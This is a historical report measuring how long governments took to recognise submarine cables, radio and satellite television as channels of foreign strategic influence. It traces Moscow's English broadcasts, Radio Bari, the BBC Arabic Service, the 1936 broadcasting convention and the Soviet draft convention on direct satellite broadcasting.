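# How long governments took to see information technologies as instruments of strategic influence

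## Deployment, recognition and lag: what is being timed

Strategic influence is a state's deliberate use of information to change what people or officials in another country believe or do. Governments have practised it under many names, including propaganda and psychological warfare, and each new means of communication has given them another channel. The history that follows traces how long governments took, after a new channel opened, to treat it as a danger to their own countries. It covers radio, satellite television, social platforms and recommender systems, and finally AI assistants, which may be at an early stage of the same pattern or may not fit it at all.

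Radio waves carry sound from a transmitter to every receiver in range, including those across a border. Satellite television relays pictures from orbit, so one broadcaster can reach households with a dish across a continent. Social platforms such as Facebook let anyone with an account publish to everyone else, including people abroad. A recommender system, such as the one behind TikTok's video feed, is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually based on that user's past behaviour. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational program that answers questions and carries out tasks. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce language.

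### What counts as influence

Governments define "influence" differently. In 2009, Eric Larson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, gave the US Army one of the broader definitions. They described influence operations as the coordinated use of diplomatic, informational, military, economic and other means to foster attitudes, behaviours or decisions that serve American interests among foreign audiences. This definition includes troop movements and aid projects. This report uses "strategic influence" more narrowly, to mean influence through information alone.

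The U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* section, which Congress enacted in 2019, defines "foreign malign influence" as a hostile effort by or for the government of a listed country to influence American policy or public opinion "through overt or covert means". The list includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and the centre's director can add others. *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, a public description of the office from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which housed the centre, limits the term to activity that is subversive, undeclared, coercive or criminal, but includes activity by non-state groups. A hostile government's radio station that openly identifies itself clearly meets the statutory definition, but whether it meets ODNI's depends on how one interprets "subversive".

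British officials accept open influence as ordinary diplomacy and reserve the word "interference" for what is covert and malign, a distinction that the House of Lords Library (2026) also found in American and Australian practice. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's state-threat legislation, said in his lecture *The Foreign Hand and Foreign Interference* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2024) that a Russian embassy could campaign openly on social media during British local elections without breaking the law, because only custom between nations restrains it. The *National Security Act 2023* takes a similar line. It requires people acting for a foreign power to register "political influence activity", but that term excludes public messages that make it reasonably clear the foreign power is behind them.

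This report defines strategic influence broadly, to include declared and undeclared messages, whether true or false. Much of what alarmed governments in the past was open, so counting only covert work when timing recognition would miss years in which ministers were plainly alarmed.

Espionage takes information out of a country, whereas an influence campaign puts information in, and sabotage does damage. The Home Office's *National Security Act Factsheet* (2023) lists the three separately. Espionage covers protected information, trade secrets and help to a foreign intelligence service; sabotage covers harm to property, sites and data; and foreign interference has its own offences. One operation can involve more than one of them. If hackers steal a candidate's emails and publish them, the theft is espionage and the publication is influence, even if every word is true. Hall discusses this case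 at length because voters learn something accurate about a candidate, and the only harm he can find is the foreign state's involvement.

Advertising is harder to separate from strategic influence because the methods are nearly the same. Hall lists fake reviews, unlabelled adverts and paid content disguised as grassroots enthusiasm as ordinary tricks of digital marketing, and thinks they might well amount to misrepresentation, one of the things that can turn lawful influence into criminal interference. The RAND team used advertising and political campaigns as case studies for army planners. Strategic influence differs in that a state pays for it, to change a policy or public mood abroad rather than to make a sale. Read literally, the definition also covers a national tourist board's posters, but nobody treats those as a security matter, so they don't distort the timing.

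An influence campaign does not have to succeed to count as one. Hall notes that under the British offence, interference in an election need not change the outcome. Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant who reviewed foreign interference in British politics for the government, concluded in March 2026 that its impact so far was difficult to ascertain. A chronology can still be compiled, because the date on which a government complained or set up an office is recorded even where the campaign's effect is unknown.

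### Starting and stopping the clock

There is no agreed way to time a government's reaction to a medium, so this report uses its own scheme. It has three possible start dates and three marks of recognition, and every lag must appear with both of its dates and the name of the country.

*First service* is the date when someone first offered the technology to the public in the country concerned. *Wide reach* is the date when about a quarter of adults or households there used it. The quarter is arbitrary, and survey figures are often too rough to fix the year exactly, but some threshold is necessary to distinguish a medium with a few thousand hobbyists from one in every fourth home. *First hostile use* is the earliest date for which there is evidence that a rival used the technology to influence that country's public. This date can move back by years when an archive opens or a company publishes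 its records.

The choice of starting point depends partly on what one expects of governments. If the lag is counted from first service, they are expected to see a danger before the technology has much of an audience. Counting from first hostile use is fairer because they only have to notice an attack, but it leaves out any time they spent ignoring a danger that experts had already described.

*Recognition* means that a government treats a technology as a security matter because of the influence it carries. Regulating media for other reasons, such as frequency interference, tax or decency, does not count. The earliest sign is usually the *first official objection*, an on-the-record complaint by a minister, legislature or diplomat. Other signs are a *standing body*, which is a permanent government office or service that monitors or responds to foreign influence, and a *binding rule*, which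 is a law, treaty, licence decision or ban. Complaining is easy and laws take time, so these signs can appear decades apart in the same country.

A single mark can also have two dates. Congress wrote the Foreign Malign Influence Center into law on 20 December 2019, and the office began operating on 23 September 2022, two years and nine months later. Where such a gap would change a result, the report needs to give both dates. General laws are harder to tie to one technology. Britain's offence of foreign interference covers both forged letters and networks of fake accounts, so it can count as a mark for a particular technology only if its sponsors had that technology in mind. They did have fake accounts in mind, since the government's examples included a troll farm (a team paid to post under false identities) that discourages vaccination.

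The *lag* is the number of years between a stated start date and a stated mark of recognition. It can be negative, as when a government objects to a service before anyone launches it.

This report dates a government's own use of a technology separately and does not count it as recognition, because a state can exploit a medium for years without fearing it. *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare* (Fairclough, 2020) traces Britain's information campaign in the First World War back to the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when Britain controlled the flow of information and manipulated its content. Britain had the world's leading cable network and could do this without feeling threatened. If such episodes counted as recognition, the most confident states would appear the most vigilant. The date of use is still worth recording, because a government that has used a tool itself has less excuse for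 being surprised when a rival uses it.

### The submarine telegraph cable

The submarine telegraph cable carried messages as electrical pulses along the sea bed. It is not one of the four cases, but it is old enough that its full history is known. Its lag depends heavily on the dates chosen for deployment and recognition.

Even the date of first deployment is debatable, because the earliest cables failed. A company laid a cable from Dover to Calais in 1850, but it soon broke on rocks off the French coast, according to the History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, a specialist website. A working cable followed in 1851. The naval historian Andrew Boyd, in *The security of subsea cables*, dates the first transatlantic link to 1858, but it failed within weeks and lasting service began only in 1866.

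The cable never achieved wide reach as defined above. Telegrams cost so much that for the first few decades only about ninety businesses regularly used the Atlantic cables, alongside governments and the press. Newspaper readers still got cabled news because a handful of news agencies gathered it by telegraph and sold it to the papers. The threshold of a quarter of adults suits a medium that people use themselves, but the cable reached them indirectly, through newspapers.

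In August 1858, President James Buchanan gave the first official response to the cable, welcoming it in a letter to Queen Victoria. He hoped that the nations of Christendom would declare it "forever neutral" and treat its messages as sacred even in wartime. *The Origins of International Agreements and Global Media*, a chapter on early communications treaties, opens with the letter. Only a generous reading would count it as recognition with no lag, because Buchanan worried that a war might interrupt the messages and expressed no concern about what they might contain.

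Envoys of 26 governments signed a convention in Paris in March 1884, *Protection of Submarine Cables*, which took effect in May 1888. It required governments to punish anyone who broke a cable wilfully or through culpable negligence, and fishing boats to keep their nets clear of repair ships. Article 15 left belligerents free to act as they wished. The convention was binding, but it had nothing to do with influence.

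Until the 1890s most governments saw the network as a neutral conduit. Germany's change of mind comes closest to a case of recognition. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified the country, tried to sway journalists in London and Paris as well as Berlin, yet he did not mind that British and French firms collected most of the news from outside Europe, even for Germany's own news agency. From the 1890s German politicians and business owners began to feel that this arrangement constrained their country. The news service had not got worse, but Germany now wanted to be an imperial power and saw its reliance on foreign firms differently. This makes it hard to measure the lag from the date of an invention, because a shift in foreign policy prompted the concern.

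American officers became interested in telegraph cables through war planning. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Telegraphy and Cable Cutting* recounts that Lieutenant William Kimball recommended cutting Cuba's cables in an 1896 plan for war with Spain. In 1898 American crews cut cables off southern Cuba, and George Dewey, who commanded the American squadron at Manila, cut the cable from Manila to Hong Kong. They did this for a military purpose, to cut Spain off from its colonies.

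Britain planned more thoroughly. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, discussed measures against Germany in 1911 and in 1912 approved a scheme for the Post Office, under Admiralty direction, to cut Germany's main international cables. On the first night of the war in August 1914, the cable ship *Alert* cut five of them in the Channel. This gave Britain influence over the news Americans received. According to PBS's *Reporting America at War*, a line from London was now the only working telegraph link between Europe and America, so German news for American readers had to get past British censors. In 1917 the British intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance. They passed it to the American ambassador and, by Fairclough's account, exaggerated the German threat in Mexico to add to the pressure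 on President Wilson.

| Event | Years after 1851 (first working cable) | Years after 1866 (lasting Atlantic service) | Status under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884: 26 governments sign the cable convention | 33 | 18 | Binding rule about damage; not recognition |
| 1890s: Germans object to their dependence on foreign news supply | 39 to 48 | 24 to 33 | Nearest to a first official objection |
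| 1898: US forces cut cables off Cuba and at Manila | 47 | 32 | A state's own use |
| 1912: Britain approves its cutting plan | 61 | 46 | Preparation for a state's own use |
| 1914: Britain cuts Germany's cables | 63 | 48 | A state's own use |

So the lag is anything from 18 to 63 years, or zero if Buchanan is included. The 63-year figure is the weakest, although both its dates are firm. It ends with a cable-cutting attack by the country with the best network, and the timing of that attack reflects the outbreak of war far more than growing fear of the medium. The German objection of the 1890s is a better endpoint because it concerned the news that the cables carried. But it has no exact year, and the table measures it from the start dates of other countries' cables. A matched German lag would begin when Germans could first buy the service, and would be shorter if that was after 1851.

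For each of the four technologies, this report records which government reacted, how, and how many years after which starting point. Later sections cover whether governments missed signals (evidence at the time that pointed to a threat) or raised false alarms (threats whose expected effects never appeared), why some moved early, how much scrutiny AI assistants already face, and whether the four records can support a forecast. Radio comes first. It grew out of wireless telegraphy, which governments valued partly because it let them reach their colonies without using Britain's cables, as Tworek (2014) explains in *Wireless Telegraphy*.

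## Radio: control of the transmitters and fear of the broadcasts

Around 1900, governments worried about who would own radio transmitters, because a navy that could signal without wires had an advantage over one that could not. About thirty years later, they began to worry about what foreign stations were broadcasting to their people. Only the later worry counts as recognition as defined above, because it concerns influence. The earlier scramble for transmitters shows that the delay was not due to governments overlooking radio.

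### Who holds the transmitter

Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian inventor who brought wireless telegraphy to market in Britain, had the War Office as his first customer. Cawte (1996), in *Making Radio into a Tool for War*, recounts that the War Office sent five of his sets to the Boer War with operators he had trained, and that the British and Italian navies also placed orders. Germany backed its own manufacturers, which later merged into Telefunken, to get around Marconi's patents. German politicians had complained in the 1890s about relying on foreigners for overseas news, and the German state acted on wireless within a few years of its invention.

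In 1903 the Kaiser invited seven nations to a wireless conference. Its official aims were world peace and free enterprise, but according to Cawte the real dispute was over the Marconi company's refusal to exchange messages with stations using rival equipment. At a second conference in 1906, most of the thirty nations present voted that ships and shore stations must accept each other's messages regardless of who made the equipment. Germany, with American support, also wanted to reserve the longer wavelengths for military and government use. Britain, where Marconi's company ran most of the ship and shore stations, kept those wavelengths open to commerce. The delegates argued about patents, wavelengths and naval advantage, as broadcasting did not yet exist.

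Britain's Wireless Telegraph Act of 1904, which Cawte calls the first of its kind in the world, gave the postmaster general power over wireless eighteen years before the public had a broadcasting service.

The United States moved more slowly, because companies and amateur operators resisted the Navy's attempts to gain a monopoly. Congress passed its first radio licensing law in 1912, after the *Titanic* sank. The law limited licences to American citizens and companies incorporated in the United States, so American Marconi qualified even though its parent company was British. When the country entered the First World War in 1917, the Navy took over all radio stations and suspended patent rights so that companies would pool their inventions.

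After the war, naval officers did not want to hand the long-distance business back to American Marconi, a foreign-controlled firm. General Electric had built an alternator that could send messages directly to Europe, and the Navy wanted to keep it away from Marconi. This led in 1919 to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), an American-controlled company that absorbed American Marconi.

Congress then tightened the rule on foreigners. The Radio Act of 1927 barred foreign citizens, governments and companies from holding a licence, as well as any company that had a foreign officer or director or more than a fifth of its voting stock in foreign hands. The Communications Act of 1934 kept those bars and extended them to parent companies, allowing the regulator to refuse a licence if foreigners held more than a quarter of the parent's stock.

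The American ban on foreign owners of radio stations is better understood as control of a strategic asset than as a sign that the United States recognised the danger of radio propaganda before anyone had aimed any at it. The ban grew out of disputes over ships, patents and wartime signalling, and it had no bearing on a transmitter in Berlin. By 1927 an American station could reach a mass audience, so the ban did keep foreign persuaders off domestic transmitters, whatever Congress's main purpose was.

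The 1912 law unintentionally pushed amateurs onto the short wavelengths, which experts thought useless. In 1921 amateurs on the Atlantic coast used them to reach their counterparts in Britain, and in 1923 Marconi found that a small short-wave transmitter gave a stronger signal at great distances than his huge long-wave stations. Short waves reflect off the upper atmosphere and come down thousands of kilometres away. Europe had three short-wave broadcasting transmitters in 1930 and more than forty by 1937, and these stations carried political talks to other continents.

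### From domestic stations to foreign audiences

Listeners in Europe needed no special equipment to hear foreign stations. International agreements divided the dial by type of service, not by country, and stations near each other could not use neighbouring wavelengths without interfering. The stations on either side of a domestic one on the dial were therefore always foreign. As transmitters grew stronger, cheap sets picked up more foreign stations.

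Grandin (1939) gives figures for that growth in *The Political Use of the Radio*. He had spent more than a year listening to political broadcasts for the Geneva Research Centre, and he took the figures from the International Broadcasting Union, the association of national broadcasters. They cover long-wave and medium-wave stations and include the Soviet Union as far as the Urals.

| Year | Total power (kW) | Stations | Average power (kW) | Strongest station (kW) |
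|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 116 | 123 | 1 | 16 |
| 1929 | 420 | 200 | 2.1 | 40 |
| 1934 | 4,500 | 253 | 18 | 500 |
| 1937 (start of year) | 7,020 | 342 | 20.5 | 500 |
| 1938 (forecast) | 8,000 | 350 | 23 | 500 |

Total power rose about 69-fold in twelve years, while the number of stations nearly tripled. Most of the proportional growth came between 1929 and 1934, when power rose nearly elevenfold. Moscow had the 500-kilowatt station.

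Transmitting capacity is only a rough guide to a government's intentions. The Soviet Union went from 4 transmitters in 1926 to 50 in 1928, while the number in the rest of Europe little more than doubled. Grandin attributes this growth to domestic policy rather than to preparation for a propaganda campaign abroad. Official reports put illiteracy at 44 per cent in 1927 and 1928, and Moscow wanted to reach people who could not read a newspaper. Lenin had already asked the Politburo to support radio for military purposes and for propaganda, so the Soviet state understood that it could use radio to persuade well before its neighbours complained, though this does not show that it feared other states' broadcasts.

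The Soviet Union also had less to fear from foreign broadcasts. Few of its citizens owned a radio set, and most listened through loudspeakers in factories, barracks and apartments, where officials chose the programme. It could broadcast to Germans and Britons with little risk that their stations would reach many Soviet listeners.

The earliest formal response came from broadcasters. In 1925, the year it was founded, the International Broadcasting Union passed resolutions asking stations and governments to take every precaution against broadcasts that would harm international relations, and its members backed the resolutions with a gentlemen's agreement. This was only three years after regular broadcasting began in Britain. The resolutions do not count as recognition by a government, because the union's members were broadcasting organisations.

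The union adopted a more precise resolution on 13 May 1933. According to the Postmaster-General's answer in Hansard (1936), the official record of the British Parliament, the resolution called it inadmissible to broadcast systematically to listeners in another country once that country's broadcasters had protested. After that, by Grandin's account, the union treated the political side of broadcasting as a matter for governments.

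### Moscow in English

Standard histories date Radio Moscow's first regular foreign-language talks to the autumn of 1929, in German, followed by French and English. The earliest firm date for an English talk in the parliamentary record is 25 November 1930. On 1 December, the Conservative MP Edward Marjoribanks asked the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, whether he knew of an English talk that Moscow had broadcast on 25 November, inciting British workers to revolution (Hansard, 1930). Henderson had no information. Marjoribanks tried to add that another talk was due the next day, but the Speaker cut him off.

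The talk went out as predicted, and on 3 December another MP, Oliver Locker-Lampson, asked what the government would do. Hansard (1930) records Henderson's reply that his department had received the full text only after one o'clock that afternoon. He thought the talk fell short of incitement to revolution but broke a Soviet undertaking about propaganda, so he was instructing the ambassador in Moscow to protest. Locker-Lampson asked if he would listen in himself that week, and Henderson said no, he thought he would be better employed.

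This is Britain's first official objection to radio as a channel of foreign influence, or at least the first with a clear date, and it came eight days after the first talk that anyone had named in Parliament. It came so quickly partly because opposition MPs were listening to Moscow's broadcasts and wanted to embarrass a Labour government that had restored relations with the Soviet Union. The two governments had also exchanged pledges against hostile propaganda in December 1929, so Henderson could object to a broadcast as he would have objected to a pamphlet, without needing a policy on radio.

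In July 1931 an MP complained that a Moscow trade union station had resumed subversive talks. He was told that the Commons Library held every English talk from Moscow since the previous December "in uninterrupted sequence", and was invited to find a breach of the pledges (Hansard, 1931). Within a few weeks of the first protest, someone was taking down Moscow's talks in full. This was a monitoring operation of sorts, though nobody had set it up as a permanent office.

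By 1935 Moscow was broadcasting in English on four nights a week, and a Conservative MP wanted the government to jam the broadcasts by transmitting noise on the same wavelength. The Postmaster-General, Sir Kingsley Wood, refused. He said ministers would be reluctant to jam any foreign country's broadcasts "except in cases of grave national emergency" (Hansard, 1935). When another member remarked that the German stations were no less objectionable than Moscow and easier to hear, Wood said he had no time to make comparisons. As an opposition MP in 1930, Wood had taunted Henderson about the number of protests outstanding.

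Other governments chose to jam foreign broadcasts. Austria jammed the Munich station in 1933 when it broadcast attacks on the Austrian government. Germany jammed Soviet and French talks and imprisoned people who gathered to hear broadcasts from Moscow. Jamming was expensive and rarely complete. Drowning out a station everywhere required a nearby jammer of equal power, and a weaker one worked only in its own neighbourhood.

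### Treaties against hostile broadcasts

Poland and Germany signed what Grandin calls a radio non-aggression pact in 1931, after Poland had officially protested about jokes told by two clowns in a German circus broadcast. Each country promised that its programmes would not compromise the "spirit of co-operation and good understanding" on which broadcasting depended, and that it would take special care with anything in the other's language. Each kept the right to broadcast some positive propaganda about itself. Other countries in Europe and South America copied the pact. In July 1939 German stations along the Polish frontier announced an anti-Polish offensive, and Poland began a daily programme in German the next evening.

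On 23 September 1931 Poland also took the idea to the League of Nations, in a memorandum on "moral disarmament", the theory that governments should disarm opinion as well as armies, through schools, film, press and radio. The next day the League's Assembly passed a resolution widening an existing inquiry into educational broadcasting to cover everything that affected good international relations. Nordenstreng and Seppä's *Collaboration of the press in the organisation of peace* traces the five years from that resolution to a treaty. The Disarmament Conference took up moral disarmament in 1932 but collapsed before the treaty was concluded.

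The treaty is the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. Its first six articles contain the obligations:

- Article 1: governments must stop any broadcast from their territory that incites people elsewhere to acts against the internal order or security of a member state.
- Article 2: they must ensure that their stations do not incite war against another member.
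- Article 3: they must stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knows, or ought to know, to be false, and must correct errors that come to light later.
- Article 4: especially in a crisis, stations must verify what they report about international relations.
- Article 5: members supply one another, on request, with material about their own civilisation and way of life.
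- Article 6: governments must write these duties into instructions for state broadcasters and into the licences or charters of the others.

Article 7 sent disputes to diplomacy first, and then to arbitration or the Permanent Court of International Justice.

Grandin gives the wrong dates for both signature (1 May 1937) and entry into force (1 April 1938). The official text, as the League of Nations (1937) printed it, ends "Done at Geneva, the twenty-third day of September" 1936. Article 8 kept the text open for signature until 1 May 1937, a date that also appears on the cover, and Grandin evidently mistook this closing date for the opening one. The United Nations, which now keeps the treaty, gives 2 April 1938 as the date of entry into force in its status record for the League of Nations convention (1936). This matches the rule that the convention would take effect sixty days after the sixth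 ratification or accession, since the sixth, South Africa's, arrived on 1 February.

The signing window also explains why counts of the signatories differ. *Influence of Radio* (1936), a news item published in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald two days after the ceremony, reported 18 signatures, while the convention's printed text has 28.

Those 28 did not include the governments that mattered most. The League of Nations' *Final Act* (1936), the formal record of the conference, lists delegates from 37 governments, but none from Germany, Japan or the United States. Italy sent an ambassador, but on 22 September, the day before the signing, he wrote that his delegation could no longer take part. Hungary attended but withheld its signature. Poland, whose memorandum had helped to start the process, also attended, but its name is missing from the printed signatures.

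The first six states to ratify or accede to the treaty were Denmark and five members of the British Empire and Commonwealth: Australia, India, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and South Africa. By the outbreak of war in September 1939, twenty states had joined, including France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and most of Scandinavia. The Soviet Union had signed with reservations but did not ratify until 1983, after the Netherlands had given notice that it was leaving. Britain gave notice in 1985.

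Nordenstreng and Seppä judge the convention "too little too late". The delay certainly hurt, since Germany was still signing radio pacts with Poland in 1931 and was not taking part by 1936. But a similar treaty signed earlier would also have been weak, because the convention asked each government to police its own transmitters and so could restrain only those already willing to comply. Some signatories clearly did not trust it. Belgium recorded that the convention left untouched whatever right it had to jam improper broadcasts, Spain reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda by all possible means, and the Soviet Union reserved the right to retaliate. Grandin, who thought the convention weak, valued it mainly for defining improper broadcasts.

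British ministers took care that the convention would not restrict their own broadcasting. In July 1937 a Labour MP, Reginald Fletcher, asked whether ratifying it would prevent Britain from broadcasting in foreign languages to answer hostile stations. Lord Cranborne, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the convention did not ban foreign-language broadcasts, that most of it applied only between members, and that it forbade at most factual falsehoods towards non-members (Hansard, 1937). Britain ratified five weeks later, on 18 August. By then the BBC was planning an Arabic service.

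### Bari and the BBC Arabic Service

British officials in the Middle East first worried about Soviet broadcasts. On 7 March 1933 the Foreign Office sent a confidential letter, preserved in its *File 1/A/25 I Broadcasting Soviet* (1933), to its representatives in Cairo, Baghdad, Ankara, Jedda and Tehran. It wrote that unofficial sources had reported the "dangerous and growing effects" of Soviet broadcasts in the region's languages, and that it was hard to find a programme that was not somewhat anti-British. It described whether Britain could or should respond as "a matter for consideration", and the question remained under consideration for nearly five years.

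Italy overtook the Soviet Union in the meantime. It began an Arabic service from its transmitter at Bari, on the Adriatic coast, which was well placed to reach the eastern Mediterranean. Cawte dates the station to 1935, the year Italy invaded Ethiopia, but historians of the subject usually date the first Arabic programmes to May 1934. The British correspondence on the station is in the India Office Records' *Broadcasting of anti-British propaganda in the Middle East*, a file that runs from January 1933 to October 1937. Soviet broadcasts fill much of its earlier part and Bari comes after them, an order that fits either year. The best working date is therefore 1934, with 1935 as the later bound. The 1935 date probably arose because Italy's quarrel with Britain over Ethiopia turned the programmes hostile.

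Bari mixed Arabic music and poetry with comic stories and political talks. Its announcers called the British fleet a museum piece and the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, a clown in the hands of the Freemasons. They reported a "seething revolt" in Transjordan, though produce from the district was still reaching market. They also alleged that British airmen had used poison gas on tribes near Aden.

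Very few Arabs owned a radio set. Grandin's table for 1938 lists about 4 sets per thousand inhabitants in Egypt, about 2 in Iraq and about 22 in Palestine, compared with 184 in Britain. Men listened together in cafés, so radio reached more people than these figures suggest, although the region falls short of this report's measure of wide reach. Fletcher told the Commons in December 1937 that Italian agents were selling sets to cafés at very low prices, and there were reports that the sets could receive only Italian stations.

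On 21 December 1936 Lieutenant-Colonel Trenchard Fowle, the senior British representative in the Persian Gulf, wrote to the Government of India proposing that Britain make its own broadcasts to the Arab world. He noted that more people in the Gulf owned radio sets, that the Soviet Union mattered less and other powers, including Italy, mattered more, and that a single language would reach a very wide area. He called the proposed broadcasts "publicity" to distinguish them from propaganda.

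Officials spent the next year on the details. They met at Broadcasting House, the BBC's headquarters, on 13 April and 11 August 1937 to discuss broadcasting in foreign languages. They argued over where to put the transmitter, with Cyprus as one candidate, and corresponded about the Arabic programmes already being broadcast from Jerusalem. The War Office wrote a paper on foreign propaganda in the region. The files also include a 74-leaf catalogue of Arabic gramophone records.

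British ministers protested to Rome without success. The first Anglo-Italian "Gentlemen's Agreement" had included a passage on propaganda, and Radio Bari broadcast the claim that Britain regarded the agreement as a childish amusement. In June 1937 Cranborne admitted in the Commons that there was "clearly no action open" to the government to stop the broadcasts. On 21 December Eden told the House he had warned the Italian ambassador that talks on better relations could not succeed while the broadcasts continued.

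The BBC Arabic Service, the corporation's first in a foreign language, opened on 3 January 1938. According to the BBC's own handbook, eight countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, had begun foreign-language broadcasting before Britain. The BBC chose a wavelength of 31.32 metres, close to the 31.26 metres used by the Italian station in Rome, so that the sets Italy had handed out, which were fixed near that wavelength, would pick up both stations.

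The corporation insisted that it was not answering propaganda with propaganda and would simply widen the audience for accurate news. Its first bulletin reported that the British authorities had that morning executed a Palestinian Arab, on the order of a military court, for carrying a revolver. The Foreign Office was dismayed, and an argument began over whether a service the government had requested should broadcast such things. The reports from Bahrain were more mundane. The Political Agent, Britain's resident official there, suggested improvements, and listeners wanted Arabic music instead of English.

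Italian stations softened their tone after the service began, and on 16 April 1938 the British and Italian governments signed a pact in which they promised to end hostile propaganda. The BBC service was not the only cause of the lull, since both governments wanted a settlement that spring. Radio Bari resumed its attacks during the Czechoslovak crisis in September.

The first bulletin came four years and ten months after the Foreign Office's letter of March 1933, three years and seven months after Bari opened (if that was in May 1934), and just over a year after Fowle's proposal. Most of the delay fell before anybody with authority had proposed a specific remedy. The March 1933 letter proves that the Foreign Office knew of the problem, but a confidential letter is not an objection on the record, so it does not count as recognition under the scheme used here. Britain was also responding as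 an imperial power. Italy's Arabic broadcasts were not aimed at British voters, and ministers acted once the target was the empire's hold on the Middle East.

### America listens late

The United States had more radio sets than any other country, about 204 per thousand people in 1938. It was also farther from hostile transmitters, but short-wave broadcasts could cross that distance. In 1933 Germany opened a service to North America from its short-wave station at Zeesen, outside Berlin. Letters to Zeesen from listeners around the world rose from 3,000 that year to more than 45,000 in 1936. Some of its programmes were sentimental greetings from grandmothers to emigrants. Others were plainly political, such as an English-language talk beamed at the United States in July 1938, which told Americans that nobody had shed as much blood as the English.

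Washington worried more about German broadcasts to Latin America than about those to American listeners. Argentine stations relayed 89 programmes from Zeesen in 1934 and 235 in 1937, and some South American editors got a German news service each evening, received by radio and already translated. The private American networks also broadcast to the region, at about one-sixth of Zeesen's power. In 1937 Emanuel Celler, a congressman from New York, introduced a bill to let the Secretary of the Navy build and run a government short-wave station. It did not pass. The bill is weak evidence that the government saw radio as an instrument of strategic influence, because it came from one member rather than from Congress as a whole, but it is the nearest American equivalent to Henderson's protest.

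In 1938 Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which required people who spread propaganda in the United States for foreign principals to register with the government. The law did not cover broadcasts from abroad, such as those from Berlin.

Private scholars set up the first systematic American monitoring of foreign broadcasts. In August 1939 Grandin ended his study by calling for an independent agency to regularly transcribe political broadcasts and judge them by the League's criteria. He gave his warmest thanks to John Whitton, a professor at Princeton. That November the university opened the Princeton Listening Center, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, to record, translate and analyse short-wave talks from Europe.

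The government took over the task fifteen months later. On 26 February 1941 President Roosevelt released money from his emergency fund for the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, to record and analyse foreign programmes. The resulting Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service was the first permanent federal office for this work. Britain had set up a comparable service at the BBC in the summer of 1939, just before the war. The United States was still at peace when it acted.

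### The British and American lags

Regular broadcasting to the public began in the United States in November 1920, with station KDKA in Pittsburgh, and in Britain in November 1922, with the BBC. Radio reached a quarter of British households around 1930, when there were a little over three million receiving licences for somewhat under twelve million households. The American census of 1930 found a set in about two homes in five, which suggests that the United States reached one-quarter around 1928. These last two dates could each be off by a year or more.

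| Start date | First official objection | Standing body | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, first service, November 1922 | 8 years (December 1930) | 15 years (January 1938) | 15 years (April 1938) |
| Britain, wide reach, about 1930 | less than 1 year (December 1930) | about 8 years (January 1938) | about 8 years (April 1938) |
| Britain, first hostile use, 25 November 1930 at the latest | 8 days (3 December 1930) | 7 years (January 1938) | 7 years (April 1938) |
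| United States, first service, November 1920 | 16 to 17 years (Celler's bill, 1937) | 20 years (February 1941) | none by 1941 |
| United States, wide reach, about 1928 | about 9 years (1937) | about 13 years (February 1941) | none by 1941 |
| United States, first hostile use, 1933 | about 4 years (1937) | about 8 years (February 1941) | none by 1941 |

Britain created a standing body about seven years after the first hostile use of radio, and the United States about eight. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the British body in the table is the Arabic Service, which answered Italy in the Middle East and did nothing about Moscow's talks to British workers. It came three and a half years after the start of the broadcasts it was meant to answer, those from Bari. If only an office that monitors foreign broadcasts counts, the British date moves to 1939, nearly nine years after Moscow's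 English talks began, and the British lag becomes slightly longer than the American one.

The last column lists "none" for the United States only because it leaves out the ownership limits. If the Radio Act of 1927 counts as a rule against foreign influence, the United States had a binding rule six years before Germany began broadcasting to it, and the lag is negative. By contrast, the 1936 convention counts as Britain's binding rule because it is a treaty about broadcast propaganda, even though it restrained the BBC and not broadcasters in Moscow, Berlin or Rome.

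The eight-day figure is the least certain, because it counts from the first English talk that an MP could date. If Moscow was already broadcasting in English late in 1929, as the histories suggest, the British lag was about a year, and for most of that time nobody complained about the talks in Parliament.

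## Satellite television: objections raised before the service existed

On 10 September 1962 the Soviet Union submitted to the United Nations a draft declaration on outer space, with a clause that prohibited using space "for propagating war, national or racial hatred or enmity between nations". Telstar, which relayed the first live television pictures across the Atlantic, had gone into orbit two months earlier, and its signal was so weak that only a ground station with an enormous antenna could receive it. *DBS Under FCC and International Regulation* (Larsen, Feitshans and colleagues, 1984) traces the Soviet campaign against foreign satellite television back to this clause and notes that no other space power raised the subject so early.

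Early satellites posed little danger to a government that controlled its own television network, because the signal came down at a ground station and the network decided whether to show it. Governments worried about the direct broadcasting satellite, a more powerful kind that transmits straight to a small dish on the viewer's house. One such satellite could cover about a million square miles, compared with at most ten thousand for a satellite feeding ground stations, and officials would have no relay station to switch off.

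### The Soviet draft convention

In 1969, the Soviet Union declared in a UN working group on direct broadcast satellites that broadcasting to a state without its consent would be illegal. In May 1970 it proposed that states could counter unauthorised broadcasts by "any available means". The group met three times and then did not meet again for about two years, as Sweden's delegate recalled in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1867th Meeting* (1972).

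On 8 August 1972 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the Assembly to take up a binding convention and attached a draft. It revived the idea of the 1936 broadcasting convention, that governments must answer for what leaves their transmitters, and went further:

- Article IV excluded programmes that promoted war, Nazism or racial hatred, along with immoral material and anything "aimed at interfering" in another state's domestic affairs or foreign policy.
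- Article V required the express consent of the receiving state.
- Article VI listed six kinds of illegal broadcast, for which the transmitting state would be liable. They included programmes that undermined local culture or traditions and programmes that misinformed the public.
- Article IX let any state use the means at its disposal against illegal broadcasts.

A government could have used Article VI against almost any news bulletin it disliked. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a milder version, with a shorter list of prohibited broadcasts and only those countermeasures that international law already allowed.

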